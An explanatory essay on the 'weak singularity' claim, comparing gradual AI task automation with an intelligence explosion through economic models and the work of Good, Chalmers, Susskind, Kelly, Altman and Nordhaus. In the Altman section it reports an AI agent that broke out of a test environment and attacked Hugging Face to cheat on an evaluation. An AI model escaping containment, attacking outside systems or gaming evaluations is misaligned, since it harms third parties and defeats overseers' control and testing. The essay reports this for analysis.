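# The Weak Singularity Claim: AI Taking Over Intelligent Tasks Gradually

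## What the weak claim says and how it differs from an intelligence explosion

The weak singularity claim is the view that artificial intelligence (AI) is gradually taking over tasks that used to need human intelligence, and that this will profoundly change the economy without a sudden runaway in machine intelligence. The name comes from a bolder idea. In writing about technology, a "singularity" usually means a period in which machines design successively better machines until they far surpass human intelligence, a process also called an intelligence explosion. The large consequences predicted by the weak claim do not depend on such a process.

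The philosopher David Chalmers, in *The Singularity* (2010), traces the word "singularity" to a conversation that Stanislaw Ulam reported in 1958, in which John von Neumann spoke of technical progress approaching "some essential singularity" in human history. The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge used the term in a 1983 opinion article, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil popularized it in a 2005 book. The label "weak singularity" has no single author, and writers have used "weak" to describe quite different ideas.

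### A fact, a trend and a forecast

The claim has three parts:

1. AI systems now do specialised tasks that used to take human intelligence.
2. The range of such tasks is widening.
3. The cumulative effect on the economy will be profound, though it will arrive gradually.

Anyone can check what AI does now by giving a system the work. The range of that work is widening, and the literature on the singularity contains a rough record of the trend. The statistician I. J. Good wrote in the 1960s, in a line found in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good’s*, that machines had the advantage in routine calculation and people in imagination. Vinge's *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) credited programs for symbolic mathematics and computer-aided design with removing low-level drudgery. The Yale economist William Nordhaus, in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2017),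 listed search, speech recognition, psychotherapy and robotic work on the road and the battlefield. By July 2026, even an article arguing that a singularity has not arrived, the University of Sydney's *Experts say we are not yet in the AI singularity* (2026), took it for granted that AI models write and run code and generate training data. These examples were chosen to suit four different arguments, so they don't measure the trend, but they clearly show its direction.

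The claim that AI will have a profound effect is a forecast, and extending a trend is a poor way to make one. The philosopher David Thorstad, in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), recalls a 1960 model that extended the growth of world population and predicted an infinite population by 2026. Forecasts can also be too low. Fisher and Severini, in *Making AI Inevitable* (2025), describe how Theodore Modis, a critic of Kurzweil, fitted an S-shaped curve to internet adoption in the early 2000s and expected it to level off at around 72%. In the United States it is now about 92% and still rising.

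A critic can accept that AI does intelligent work today and still reject the forecast of profound change. The economist Daron Acemoglu roughly takes this position. Fisher and Severini report that he limits his estimates of AI's impact to ten years, finds a small impact, and warns against hype. Herbert Simon, a pioneer of computer science and a leading economist, went further in granting what AI could do. He wrote in 1965 that computers would, "in our time", be able to do anything a man can do, yet he expected a "continuing, but not greatly accelerated, rise in productivity".

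Nordhaus, who retells this, thinks Simon's two beliefs conflict, because productivity would greatly accelerate if computers could do everything that people can do. That seems right if computers reach that point, but the weak claim mostly concerns the long period before then, when machines can do only some things. How much their abilities would raise output during that period is much less certain.

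### Tasks, jobs and what "profound" would look like in the figures

Economists who study automation analyze tasks more than jobs. A task is a unit of work that a person or a machine can do, and a job is a bundle of tasks. A claims handler at an insurance company, for example, might spend an hour on each claim: 15 minutes reading the file, 15 checking it against the policy, 15 writing the decision letter and 15 on the phone to the customer. If software takes over the letter, the handler still has three tasks and each claim takes 45 minutes, so labour productivity, which is output per hour worked, rises by a third. If software takes over everything except the phone call, labour productivity rises to four times its original level. Even perfect software for reading and writing cannot raise it further, because the call still takes 15 minutes.

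The insurer has also paid for the software and the computers, which labour productivity does not take into account. Total factor productivity includes them because it is the part of output growth that remains after economists subtract the contributions of additional labour and capital.

*Total factor productivity growth = output growth − (capital share × growth of capital) − (labour share × growth of hours worked)*

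Suppose output grows by 3% in a year, capital by 3% and hours by 1%, and that owners of capital receive 40% of national income. Then capital accounts for 1.2 percentage points of the growth and labour for 0.6, which leaves 1.2 for total factor productivity. Labour productivity grew by about 2% in the same year. The two measures can diverge because a country that spends heavily on machines can raise output per hour without finding a better way to use them.

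The 40% in this example is the capital share, the part of national income that goes to owners of capital rather than workers. When software takes over the decision letter, some of the handler's pay can go to whoever owns the software. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* sets out a simple model by the economist Joseph Zeira in which this happens across the whole economy. If technology improves at a rate *g* and the capital share is *α*, output per worker grows in the long run at *g*/(1 − *α*). With *g* at 1%, raising the capital share from one third to one half raises growth from 1.5% to 2%. But automation continued throughout the twentieth century while US growth and the US capital share stayed roughly stable, so Zeira's model must leave something out.

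Nobody has agreed on how much faster growth would have to be to count as profound, and the forecast is hard to test until someone picks a figure. Compounding explains how a change can be both gradual and profound. If labour productivity grows by 2% a year, output per hour is 64% higher after 25 years. If it grows by 3% a year, a difference few people would notice in any single year, output per hour is 109% higher.

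Economists often treat AI as a general-purpose technology, one that spreads through the whole economy, keeps improving and prompts further inventions. The standard example is electricity, which is awkward for the weak claim because it changed almost every industry over several decades and nobody calls that a singularity. AI is supposed to differ in the kind of work it takes over. In a 2025 Forbes article, the futurist Calum Chace distinguishes mechanisation, in which machines replace human and animal muscle, from cognitive automation, in which they replace knowledge work. Someone who thinks this distinction makes little economic difference will think the weak claim describes ordinary automation and that "singularity" is too grand a word for it.

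### Good's argument

Unlike the weak claim, the intelligence explosion has a definite author. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966, though many later writers date it to 1965), Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better machine than people can, that machine could design a better one still, and human intelligence "would be left far behind". Good concluded that the ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Later writers often omit this condition, but Vinge, who quotes the passage at greater length than most, includes it. Good also thought it more likely than not that someone would build such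 a machine before 2000.

Chalmers reformulated the argument using three levels of machine intelligence. AI is at least as intelligent as an average human. AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. AI++, or superintelligence, is as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. His premises are that there will be AI before long, that AI+ will follow soon after AI, and that AI++ will follow soon after AI+. He adds the proviso "absent defeaters", meaning disasters, a lack of will to build such systems, or deliberate prevention. He uses "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades, although he thinks years would not be unreasonable for the later steps.

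An intelligence explosion differs from the weak claim in its mechanism: better machines produce still better machines, with gains that do not peter out. Speed alone does not separate the two ideas, because an intelligence explosion on Chalmers's terms could take a few decades, about as long as many people would expect the gradual automation of office work to take.

The weak point in Good's reasoning is whether the gains peter out, since he asserted the explosion without showing that each generation would add as much as the one before. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who takes the explosion seriously, made this the central question of *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). He borrowed the multiplication factor *k* from nuclear physics, where it is the average number of neutrons that one neutron produces through fission. The reaction dies away if *k* is below 1 and grows if it is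 above 1. In the first reactor to sustain a chain reaction, in Chicago in 1942, *k* was 1.0006 and the neutron level doubled every two minutes. The doubling was that slow because a small fraction of the neutrons emerge late. If *k* had been 1.0006 for the prompt neutrons alone, which are released immediately, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second.

Yudkowsky uses *k*, from the chain reaction in uranium, as a metaphor for the return on using intelligence to make more intelligence. If *k* is below 1, the result is a "fizzle", in which smarter machines bring little further gain. If *k* is well above 1, the result is an explosion. If *k* is just above 1, the result is what he calls "combustion", in which the first AI systems do a small part of the economy's mental work, cheaper ones do more, and the growth rate of the whole economy climbs continuously. Combustion begins just as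 the weak claim describes, but it need not stay mild. Yudkowsky links this view to the economist Robin Hanson, who predicted that the world economy would eventually double in size at intervals of between a month and a year. That would be explosive growth, far faster than any in history, but it would not require a machine smarter than the smartest person.

The weak claim also leaves room for AI to help with AI research. According to the University of Sydney article, AI models already help improve parts of AI systems, for instance by tuning prompts, but a model does not edit its own weights (the numbers that training adjusts) as it runs, and every improvement comes from a training or engineering process that people start. This is a fair reason to say that Good's machine does not exist yet. It does not settle whether gains can compound, because Good's argument depends on how much each generation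 adds to the next, not on whether people start each round.

### How much the word "singularity" requires

Chalmers distinguishes three senses of "singularity". In the loose sense, it is any process in which ever faster technological change leads to unpredictable consequences. The moderate sense, which he treats as the core meaning, is Good's intelligence explosion. The strict sense requires speed and intelligence to go to infinity.

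The idea of infinite intelligence rests on a calculation. Suppose computing speed doubles after every two years of design work, and the designers are AI systems running on those computers. The first doubling takes two years. The designers then think twice as fast, so the second takes one year, the third six months and the fourth three months. The sum 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … never exceeds 4, so an unlimited number of doublings fits into four years. If each new machine is also 10% more intelligent than the last, intelligence passes every finite level within those four years. Chalmers notes that physical limits would stop the process at some point, but he doubts that the human brain is close to them.

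The weak claim doesn't fully meet any of these definitions. The loose sense comes closest, but it requires accelerating change, and machines could take over tasks at a steady pace. "Weak singularity" is therefore strictly a misnomer, though the term "singularity" has been used loosely before. *Multidimensionality of Legal Singularity (2020)*, on AI that does legal reasoning, lists three rival meanings of "singularity" (machines reaching human intelligence, surpassing it, or setting off an explosion) and then drops both superintelligence and the explosion from its requirements.

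Thorstad offers a more useful test. Following earlier writers, he says that a singularity hypothesis names a quantity and claims that its growth will accelerate and lead to a discontinuity in human history. In the version he examines and rejects, the quantity is the general intelligence of artificial agents, and it must grow very fast. At 2% a year, intelligence would take almost 350 years to grow a thousandfold. If it doubled every two years, it would take 20 years. In one model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, intelligence grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months.

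Nordhaus's economic singularity and the weak claim both look different when they go through the same test.

| | Intelligence explosion (Thorstad's version) | Economic singularity (Nordhaus) | Weak claim |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Quantity | General intelligence of artificial agents | Output of the economy | Range of intelligent tasks that machines do |
| Accelerating growth | Yes, sustained over several orders of magnitude | Yes, once technology crosses a boundary | Possible, but not necessary |
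| Discontinuity | Machines far more intelligent than people decide humanity's future | Growth rises sharply after the boundary | None; the change accumulates |

The quantity in the weak claim also has a limit of 100% if it is measured as the share of existing work that machines do. Models of an intelligence explosion have no such obvious limit on intelligence.

Thorstad distinguishes economic claims from the hypothesis he attacks. In a footnote he describes them as weaker, highly contentious, and worth serious consideration, and he refers readers to Nordhaus. His objections to runaway intelligence therefore do not directly apply to the weak claim. Yudkowsky, who believes in an intelligence explosion, also warns that it is a different thesis from a general economic or technological speedup. His example is again Hanson, who modelled an economy in which computers can run copies of scanned human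 brains, so that capital can be freely converted into skilled labour. That economy doubles in a matter of months, although no mind in it is smarter than an existing human. The agreement between a sceptic and a believer is a good reason to judge the economic question by its own evidence.

### Other things that go by "weak", "soft" and "economic singularity"

The weak claim most closely resembles what Nordhaus calls a "soft version" of the theory that growth will accelerate, which he mentions in passing and attributes to the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Andrew McAfee and Hal Varian. The two ideas largely overlap, but Nordhaus is writing about accelerating growth, and machines could take over tasks for decades while the growth rate stays level, as happened for most of the last century.

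*A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (Kendiukhov, 2020) defines a weak singularity as the point when machine intelligence exceeds human intelligence, and a strong one as the point when machine intelligence approaches infinity in finite time. Even this weak singularity is much stronger than the weak claim, which can be true even if machines never match people overall.

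Vinge used "weak superhumanity" for a humanlike mind that runs much faster than a human one. Strong superhumanity would be a better kind of mind, and he doubted that speed could substitute for it, since a thousand years of a dog's thinking might not yield one human insight. This distinction has little to do with the weak claim, but Vinge's view of automation does. He expected automation to replace "higher and higher level jobs" on the way to the singularity, and he treated this as a symptom of its approach. Gradual automation therefore supports the weak claim, but it is also what someone who expects an intelligence explosion would expect to see before it. Distinguishing the two requires evidence on whether AI progress speeds up further AI progress, which a longer list of automated tasks would not provide.

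The term "weak AI" causes a different confusion. *The Singularity, or How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love AI* explains that, in the philosopher John Searle's sense, strong AI aims at machines that really think and understand, while weak AI only simulates intelligent behaviour. The weak singularity claim takes no side on this, because the insurance company needs a correct letter whether or not the software understands it. Chalmers likewise measures intelligence by behaviour alone when he discusses the intelligence explosion. Other authors use "weak AI" for systems that do only one kind of task. *Keep the Future Human (2023)* uses it that way but, in the same table, also applies "weak" to general-purpose systems that perform at an average human level.

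"Economic singularity" also has two meanings. Nordhaus means a boundary after which growth accelerates sharply. Chace, whom *Disbelieve accept resist steer simplify or enhance (2024)* credits with coining the term, means the point at which most people can no longer earn a living from work. In *The economic singularity discussion paper and questions*, he argues that AI will eventually take the new jobs that automation creates, unless progress stops or machine intelligence reaches a limit. The weak claim predicts neither outcome, and either could happen without the other. Output might accelerate while people stay employed in work that machines do badly, or paid work might dwindle while the economy grows at its usual pace.

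A draft by Albuquerque, Araujo and Albuquerque, *The occupational singularity*, also deals with employment. They define their singularity as the point at which technology can cause unprecedented, accelerating destruction and creation of occupations, and they see a break in the nature of technical progress from about 1980. Their model has a single turning point, but they concede that in reality different firms and industries reach it at different times, which is close to the gradual process in the weak claim. In *Robots and AI at work* (2018), Upchurch describes a far more extreme singularity, an end-point at which an ultraintelligent machine does and makes everything. After reviewing the actual use of robots, he concludes that this end-point is "far from imminent", which does not count against the weak claim.

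Fisher and Severini use "weak" in another sense when they divide the wider debate into transformationalists, who expect AI to change society fundamentally once it matches or surpasses people across a range of tasks, and sceptics, who doubt this. Strong transformationalists such as Kurzweil consider the change inevitable. Weak ones such as Bostrom consider it likely if current trends continue and superintelligence is feasible. Weak sceptics such as Modis are willing to make long-range forecasts but expect slower growth or an eventual plateau. Strong sceptics such as the philosopher Margaret Boden doubt that anyone can usefully forecast so far ahead.

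"Weak" in this scheme refers to confidence, not to how gradual the change will be. The weak singularity claim does not correspond to any one of the four positions. Modis, for instance, could accept it and still expect a plateau, provided that the plateau comes after machines have taken over a large part of the work.

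## The case that a gradual singularity is under way

In 1965, Herbert Simon believed that computers would match people at everything but that productivity would not greatly accelerate, a position close to the weak claim. He and Allen Newell, another founder of AI research, had forecast in a 1957 speech that machines would fairly soon handle the same range of problems as the human mind. This was still some way off in 2020, when Conversable Economist discussed the speech in *1957: When Machines That Think, Learn, and Create Arrived*. Simon based his belief about productivity on an economic model, which helps explain why he was calm about the effects of machines he expected to be so capable.

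### Simon's model and Nordhaus's reply

Digitopoly's *An old result on automation and wages* (2019) works through the model. Competition pushes the price of a good down to what it costs to make, so if the price is 1,

*wa* + (1 + *r*)*b* = 1

where *w* is the wage, *a* is the labour needed for one unit of output, *r* is the interest rate and *b* is the capital needed. Suppose a unit takes half an hour of labour and half a unit of capital, and the interest rate is 10%. The hourly wage must then be 0.9. If automation cuts the labour to 0.4 hours and the interest rate stays put, the wage rises to 1.125. If automation cuts the capital to 0.4 units instead, the wage rises to 1.12.

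Workers gain in both cases because savers supply more capital whenever it is profitable, while the number of workers is roughly fixed, and the gains go to whatever is in fixed supply. Simon arrived at this argument by asking what had happened to horses. When demand for horses fell, their numbers soon fell too, but the human workforce doesn't adjust to the market like that. He thought technology could lower wages only if it required so much extra capital that interest rates rose sharply.

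Simon also expected people to keep a good deal of work. In a 1960 essay on the company of 1985, which Langlois (2002) revisits in *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work*, he wrote that the human advantage lay in a brain that solves problems flexibly, in the senses and hands, and in legs that can cross rough ground.

The economist Robert Heilbroner argued in the 1960s that machines were duplicating more and more social tasks and would gradually make human labour redundant, as The Wilson Quarterly's *Automation Anxiety* (2013) recounts. Simon replied in a letter to The New York Review of Books in May 1966. He wrote that unemployment was below 4% and falling after half a century of rapid technical advance, so economic institutions, not technology, must determine how many people have work. He also defended his forecasts of average income: $14,000 a year in 1986, $28,000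 in 2006 and $112,000 in 2046. These figures imply steady growth of about 3.5% a year, which doubles income every 20 years. Income in 2046 would be eight times what it was in 1986 without any acceleration, so the change would be both gradual and profound.

Nordhaus accepts that better technology must raise wages, interest rates or both, but he rejects Simon's assumption that capital's share of national income would stay nearly constant. If computers can do anything a person can do, firms can replace people with computers throughout the economy, and capital's share should rise. In Zeira's model, if technology improves by 1% a year and capital's share is 90%, output per worker grows by 10% a year. Simon's calm about productivity was therefore reasonable only if computers fell well short of what he expected. For a long time most labour economists thought computers would fall short, and they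 had a theory of which tasks computers could not do.

### Why lists of what machines cannot do keep failing

The theory came from the economists David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane, who in 2003 divided work into routine tasks, which computers could take over, and non-routine tasks, in which computers could only help. Economists call this the ALM hypothesis, after their initials. The economist Daniel Susskind (2017), in *Re-Thinking the Capabilities of Machines in Economics*, reconstructs the reasoning behind it:

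1. People do many tasks using what the philosopher Michael Polanyi called tacit knowledge. A driver can turn left across oncoming traffic but cannot state the rules that she follows in doing it.
2. A computer can do a task only by following explicit rules that a programmer has written.
3. No programmer can write down rules that nobody can state.
4. Computers are therefore confined to tasks whose rules people can state, which are the routine ones.

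The argument is valid, and it led to predictions. Autor, Levy and Murnane gave driving through city traffic as an example of a task that computers could not yet do, and a kind of driverless car appeared two years later. In 2013 Autor and David Dorn said that computers could not take orders or wait at tables. Later that year, the restaurant chains Chili's and Applebee's announced that they were installing 100,000 tablets for customers to order and pay. In 2015 Autor gave identifying a bird from a fleeting glimpse as another example of a task beyond computers, and an app that did it came out within months. Computers also came to read scrawled handwriting on cheques and diagnose illness, both of which were on the original list of non-routine tasks.

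Some of these failures are less complete than they sound. Susskind notes that the driverless cars of 2005 had a low level of autonomy, and restaurant tablets don't carry plates. The original claim was also only that the limit held "at present". And Susskind picked predictions that failed, so his examples don't show what share of such predictions have held up. Still, driving was a main example for both the hypothesis and Polanyi. Since the hypothesis got it wrong within a few years, it probably misdescribed the limit.

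Economists have explained the failures in two ways. Autor's explanation, from 2014 and 2015, keeps the hypothesis. He argued that machines learning from examples can infer the tacit rules people follow without knowing it, so tasks that looked non-routine were more routine than anyone realised. Susskind thinks this is at best a partial explanation, because step 2 allows a programmer or a learning algorithm to use rules that no person has ever followed. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined 200 million positions a second, which no grandmaster does. A system built from 129,450 past cases could tell whether a skin lesion was cancerous as accurately as dermatologists could, without any dermatologist having to explain how she knew. Google's early driverless car compared its sensor readings with detailed maps prepared in advance, so Autor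 himself likened it to a train on invisible tracks.

Studying human skill might reveal where automation will stop if machines can only recover the rules that people already follow. But if machines can use any rules that work, our inability to explain a skill doesn't help us predict how long only people will have it. Susskind even finds signs that the tasks people can't explain are easier to automate, the opposite of the old prediction. The AI researcher Andrew Ng suggested in 2016 that AI could probably automate, then or soon after, any mental task that takes a typical person less than a second of thought, and people do most of those tasks without knowing how.

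Susskind replaces "routine" with "routinisable". A task is routinisable if someone can compose a routine that lets a machine do it, whether or not the routine resembles anything a person does, and the set of such tasks changes over time. This is surely closer to the truth but much less informative. The usual way to find out whether a task is routinisable is to build the machine, so the new hypothesis rules out very little and can't fail as the old one did. Susskind's argument removes a barrier that economists had relied on, but it doesn't show that no other barrier exists, or how quickly machines will take over tasks.

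In his later work, he therefore stops trying to draw a line between what machines can and cannot do. He assumes instead that they will gradually, unpredictably but relentlessly take on more of the tasks that people do, a process he calls task encroachment. This description has aged well, since it covers both the slow decades and the fast ones and doesn't require any machine to resemble a human mind. It also matches the second part of the weak claim almost word for word, but it gives no reason to think that the process will be quick or broad enough to transform an economy.

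### Compounding, recombination and output that nobody counts

In *The Second Machine Age* (2014), Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee argued that the effects of digital technology should grow because it has unusual properties: it improves exponentially, its products cost almost nothing to copy, and people can combine those products without using them up.

The exponential improvement is the best documented of these. Nordhaus calculates that the cost of a standard computation fell by an average of 53% a year between 1940 and 2014. Brynjolfsson and McAfee illustrate this kind of growth with the story of the inventor of chess, who asks his ruler for one grain of rice on the first square of the board, two on the second, four on the third and so on. The first half of the board takes about four billion grains, a large but manageable amount, but the 64th square alone takes about nine quintillion.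 Counting from 1958 and assuming that computing power doubles every 18 months, they calculate that it reached the second half of the board in 2006. On this view, the most striking applications of computing arrived late because the early doublings added so little in absolute terms.

Much invention is recombination, or putting existing things together. A navigation app, for example, combines a map, a satellite receiver, a mobile phone and reports from other drivers. Ten components can form 45 pairs, 20 can form 190, and 100 can form 4,950. Each new component adds more combinations than the one before it, and software remains available to everyone else after someone has built it into a product. Most combinations are useless, and Brynjolfsson and McAfee accept that the difficulty then shifts from having ideas to sorting through them. This is one reason they thought large numbers of connected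 people, and better machines, would matter so much.

Nordhaus's figure poses a problem for this argument, because the cost of computing had already been collapsing for 74 years while economic growth remained ordinary. Hal Varian, then Google's chief economist, responded to this problem at a Brookings Institution panel in 2016, arguing that official statistics miss much of the gain. Gross domestic product (GDP) adds up what people pay for. A family that used to buy a camera, film and prints now takes far more pictures on a phone, at no charge per picture. The family is better off, but measured spending on photography has fallen. The same is true of maps, encyclopaedias and many other things that smartphones have replaced.

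Varian is right that such gains exist. But free services such as broadcast television existed before smartphones, so mismeasurement can explain why growth has not sped up only if the uncounted gains have become much larger than before. Economists can test that against the growth data. Nordhaus calls all three men's position a "soft version", which fits because none of their arguments depends on a machine that designs its own successor.

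### Kelly's soft singularity

In *The Inevitable* (2016), Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of *Wired* magazine, contrasted a "hard" singularity, in which a superintelligence leaves humanity behind, with a "soft" one, which he thought more likely. In the soft version, people, AI systems and networks grow together into something so large and interdependent that no individual can fully perceive it, and people come to depend entirely on what they have made. It is a singularity because of its scale, and requires no runaway machine.

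In an essay the following year, Kelly explained why he did not expect the hard version. He argued that intelligence isn't a single quantity, like loudness, that can be turned up. A squirrel remembers where it put thousands of acorns, which no person could do, and nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin and a gorilla by intelligence. He therefore expected a growing variety of artificial minds, each good at particular things, and preferred to compare this to the Cambrian explosion, when many new kinds of animal appeared, rather than to a nuclear explosion. His precedent was industrial machines, which as a group outdo people at every physical feat, although no single machine can do everything an average person does.

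Kelly also attacked what he called "thinkism", the belief that a lack of intelligence is all that holds progress back. He argued that thinking about the existing literature can't reveal how cells age. Someone has to run experiments, and the pace of the cells limits how fast those can go. Physicists a thousand times cleverer than today's would still need a collider to learn anything new about particles. This is Kelly's most durable argument, and it supports the weak claim in particular because it accepts that machines will do more and more of the thinking but gives a reason to expect gradual results.

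Kelly's expectation of many narrow minds has held up less well. He thought a general-purpose system would always lose to specialised ones, as a Swiss army knife loses to a proper set of tools. By July 2026, Riemer and Peter (2026), two sceptics at the University of Sydney, were writing in *Sam Altman says we're 'in the singularity' with AI* that a single kind of system would outperform nearly all of us at drafting a contract, writing code or explaining a diagnosis with empathy. They share Kelly's view that people and machines can't be ranked on a single scale of intelligence. But a claims handler's prospects depend on whether software can do her tasks, and general systems can do more kinds of tasks than Kelly expected.

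### Is Altman's gentle singularity weak?

Sam Altman, who heads a company that builds these systems, set out the best-known vision of a gradual singularity in *The Gentle Singularity* (June 2025). He wrote that "the takeoff has started" and that so far it was much less strange than one would expect. He noted that people are amazed that AI can write a beautiful paragraph, and soon ask when it will write a beautiful novel. He expected the change to come "bit by bit", along an exponential curve that always looks vertical when you look ahead and flat when you look back.

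Altman is right that no moment on an exponential curve stands out as the break. If something doubles every year, each year adds about as much as all previous years put together. Anyone living through such growth could find each step manageable and still end up in an unrecognisable world. Altman expects whole classes of jobs to disappear along the way, and he thinks a few decades of gradual changes "will have amounted to something big".

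Much of this is the weak claim in more excited language, but the rest of Altman's essay goes further. He thinks speeding up AI research may be the most significant use of advanced AI, and he imagines a decade's worth of research taking a year or even a month. He calls the use of existing tools to build better ones "a larval version of recursive self-improvement". He also describes a physical loop, in which the first million humanoid robots mine the minerals, drive the trucks and run the factories that produce more robots, chips and data centres. These are the mechanisms of an intelligence explosion and explosive growth. A smooth curve doesn't rule out either, since a chain reaction is also smooth.

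The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz made the same complaint within days in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*. Altman reassures his readers that in the 2030s people will still love their families and swim in lakes. Mowshowitz points out that people did those things in 1000 BCE, so the reassurance amounts to saying that people will be alive. He could not see how anyone could expect robots, superintelligence and wonders beyond imagination by about 2035 and still think human life would go on much as before. He also reprints an objection from Robin Hanson. One of Altman's few pieces of economic evidence is that some scientists say AI has made them two or three times more productive. If that were so, Hanson asked, wouldn't their wages have doubled or tripled? Pay can lag behind productivity for years, so the objection doesn't refute the scientists, but it is a good reason to be cautious about people's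 own estimates of how much a tool helps them.

Journalists have differed on which claim Altman is making. Kahn (2025), in *Past the event horizon?*, took the essay's "event horizon" to be the point at which AI begins to improve itself. When Altman said on a podcast in July 2026 that "we are now, like, in the singularity", Zahn (2026), in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived*, also took him to mean technology that can improve itself. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, contrasted Altman's gradual transformation with the unmistakable break that Kurzweil predicted. Riemer and Peter concluded that Altman's remark was wrong by Vinge's definition, which requires a machine that exceeds human intelligence and improves itself.

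The remark came days after an agent running on two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face to cheat on an evaluation. Elon Musk also declared that the singularity had arrived. Brian Jackson of Info-Tech Research Group, whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed, gave good reasons to think the incident did not show this. The models were pursuing a task people had set, and OpenAI was able to shut them down. The deeper problem, as Quiroz-Gutierrez points out, is that if the singularity consists of wonders becoming routine, one can treat every new capability as a further sign that it has arrived, and it is hard to say what would count against it.

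On balance, Altman's version isn't weak. "Gentle" describes how the change feels to those who live through it, but the weak claim is about what drives the change, and in Altman's account much of it is driven by machines that help to improve machines. This resembles what Yudkowsky calls combustion, and it could become an explosion if each round of improvement brought large enough gains. Some of Altman's peers are working towards stronger versions of this loop. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) reports that Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, is leaving to launch a company that aims to accelerate machine-learning research and eventually automate it. Altman's account is therefore useful evidence of how ordinary the early stages can feel, but it gives little support to the view that there will be no runaway later.

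### From automated tasks to a transformed economy

All of these writers argue that automating a growing range of tasks leads to a very different economy. That inference needs several premises, which a little arithmetic can show. In a simple model, the whole economy works like an insurance office where every claim requires the same set of tasks, and machines do their part instantly and for free. If machines take over a share *s* of the original working time, output per hour becomes 1/(1 − *s*) times what it was.

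| Share of working time taken over | Output per hour, compared with the start | Average yearly growth if this takes 25 years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 1.1 times | 0.4% |
| 25% | 1.3 times | 1.2% |
| 50% | 2 times | 2.8% |
| 90% | 10 times | 9.6% |

The first column shows the share of paid time, so the tasks that machines take over must be ones on which people spend many paid hours. A long list of automated tasks doesn't guarantee this. For example, identifying birds at a glance is impressive for a machine, but very few people are paid to do it.

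To be adopted, a machine must also cost firms less than the person it would replace. Some robots fold laundry more productively than people do, but they are so expensive that paying a cleaner makes more sense. Machines may therefore be able to take over far more tasks than they actually do, and only the machines in use affect output.

The hours saved must then go into producing something else. If software saves the claims handler 15 minutes on each claim, she must either handle more claims or be let go and find other useful work. Simon took this for granted because it had happened in labour markets for half a century.

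The premise most likely to fail is that the set of tasks never changes, which is implied by measuring automation as a share of "original working time". With a fixed set of tasks, the growth rate climbs even when automation proceeds at a constant pace. If machines take over another 2% of the original hours every year, output per hour grows by about 2% in the first year, by 4% in the year after they reach the halfway mark, and by 11% in the year after they reach 80%. This is another form of Nordhaus's objection to Simon, that steadily automating a fixed set of tasks cannot produce steady growth for ever. Twentieth-century growth probably stayed steady despite automation because people kept taking up new kinds of work that machines could not yet do, so the share left to people never shrank as it does in the table. Altman expects that to continue, writing that we will "figure out new things to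 do and new things to want". If he is right and new work appears as fast as machines absorb the old, incomes could still multiply by eight in 60 years, as Simon forecast, and the growth figures would look much as they did during earlier mechanisation with looms and tractors.

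## The case that AI is ordinary automation

Several economists and computer scientists accept that AI does intelligent work but see little reason to call the change a "singularity" if AI raises incomes at about the pace that looms and tractors did. They argue that machines have been taking over human tasks for two centuries, that new technology spreads slowly however capable it is, and that the total savings from AI are likely to be small.

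### Old wine in new bottles

Naudé (2019) points out in *The Race against the Robots and the Fallacy of the Giant Cheesecake* that AI is only one of many technologies that can automate tasks. The power loom, for example, automated weaving in 1784. In a section titled "Old wine in new bottles?", Nordhaus discusses a similar objection from an early reader of his paper on the economic singularity. The reader pointed out that machines can fly and computers can do the most complex calculations, yet neither has made people obsolete. Businesses took years or decades to learn how to use steam and electricity. Big data had not replaced doctors or nurses, and it had made almost no inroads into carpentry.

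Nordhaus replies that steam, electricity and internet shopping made human workers more productive, whereas machines in a singularity would replace human intelligence. In his example, cutting an aeroplane's crew from two pilots to one doubles labour productivity, while removing the last pilot, as in a drone, makes it infinite.

On a one-hour flight with 100 passengers, two pilots carry 50 passengers per hour of pilot labour, and a single pilot carries 100. A pilot on the ground who supervises ten such flights at once carries 1,000. With no pilot at all, the calculation becomes 100 divided by zero, because the flight uses no pilot labour.

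If each pilot's pay makes up 5% of the cost of a flight, removing the first pilot saves the airline 5% and removing the last saves another 5%. The airline still pays for fuel, aircraft and mechanics. Labour productivity becomes infinite partly because it is calculated here by dividing by the number of pilots, which falls to zero. But Nordhaus is right that removing the last pilot changes what limits the number of flights. The airline no longer has to double its pilots to double its flights, though it still has to find enough planes, fuel and mechanics. For a whole economy to escape the limit set by labour, machines would also have to replace the mechanics and everyone else whose work the flights depend on. The example therefore describes when AI would stop being a continuation of earlier automation, but it doesn't show that AI has reached that point.

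Nordhaus also considers the argument that people will always find new work, which he describes as a race between task automation and task innovation. After decades of work and trillions of lines of code, AI might master everything people did in 2016, from piloting to carpentry. By then there would be a new list of tasks, just as programming in Julia and designing self-driving cars were recent additions in his account. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo modeled this race in 2016, with people keeping an advantage in newer and more complex tasks. Nordhaus thinks this leaves out superintelligent machines, which would take over the job of automating tasks and could then automate faster than anyone invented new work.

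He calls this highly speculative, and it defends the intelligence explosion, which the weak claim does not require. Even without superintelligence, AI could still differ from past automation. A loom could only weave, so a person who lost weaving work could move to a new trade that no machine could do. A general AI system might be able to do part of a new trade on the day the trade appears. If that became common, people would lose the head start in new trades that has kept them employed since 1784, even if no machine were smarter than they are.

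Both sides accept the same facts about looms and pilots. This fits Fisher and Severini's argument that disputes about the future of AI are mostly disagreements about the history of technological change, and only secondarily about the technology.

### Which of the older doubts have survived

Naudé surveyed the economics of AI in 2019 and concluded that neither massive job losses nor a singularity was imminent. In a section headed "The singularity can be cancelled", he called superintelligence a matter for science fiction, but some of the reasons he gave are less convincing now.

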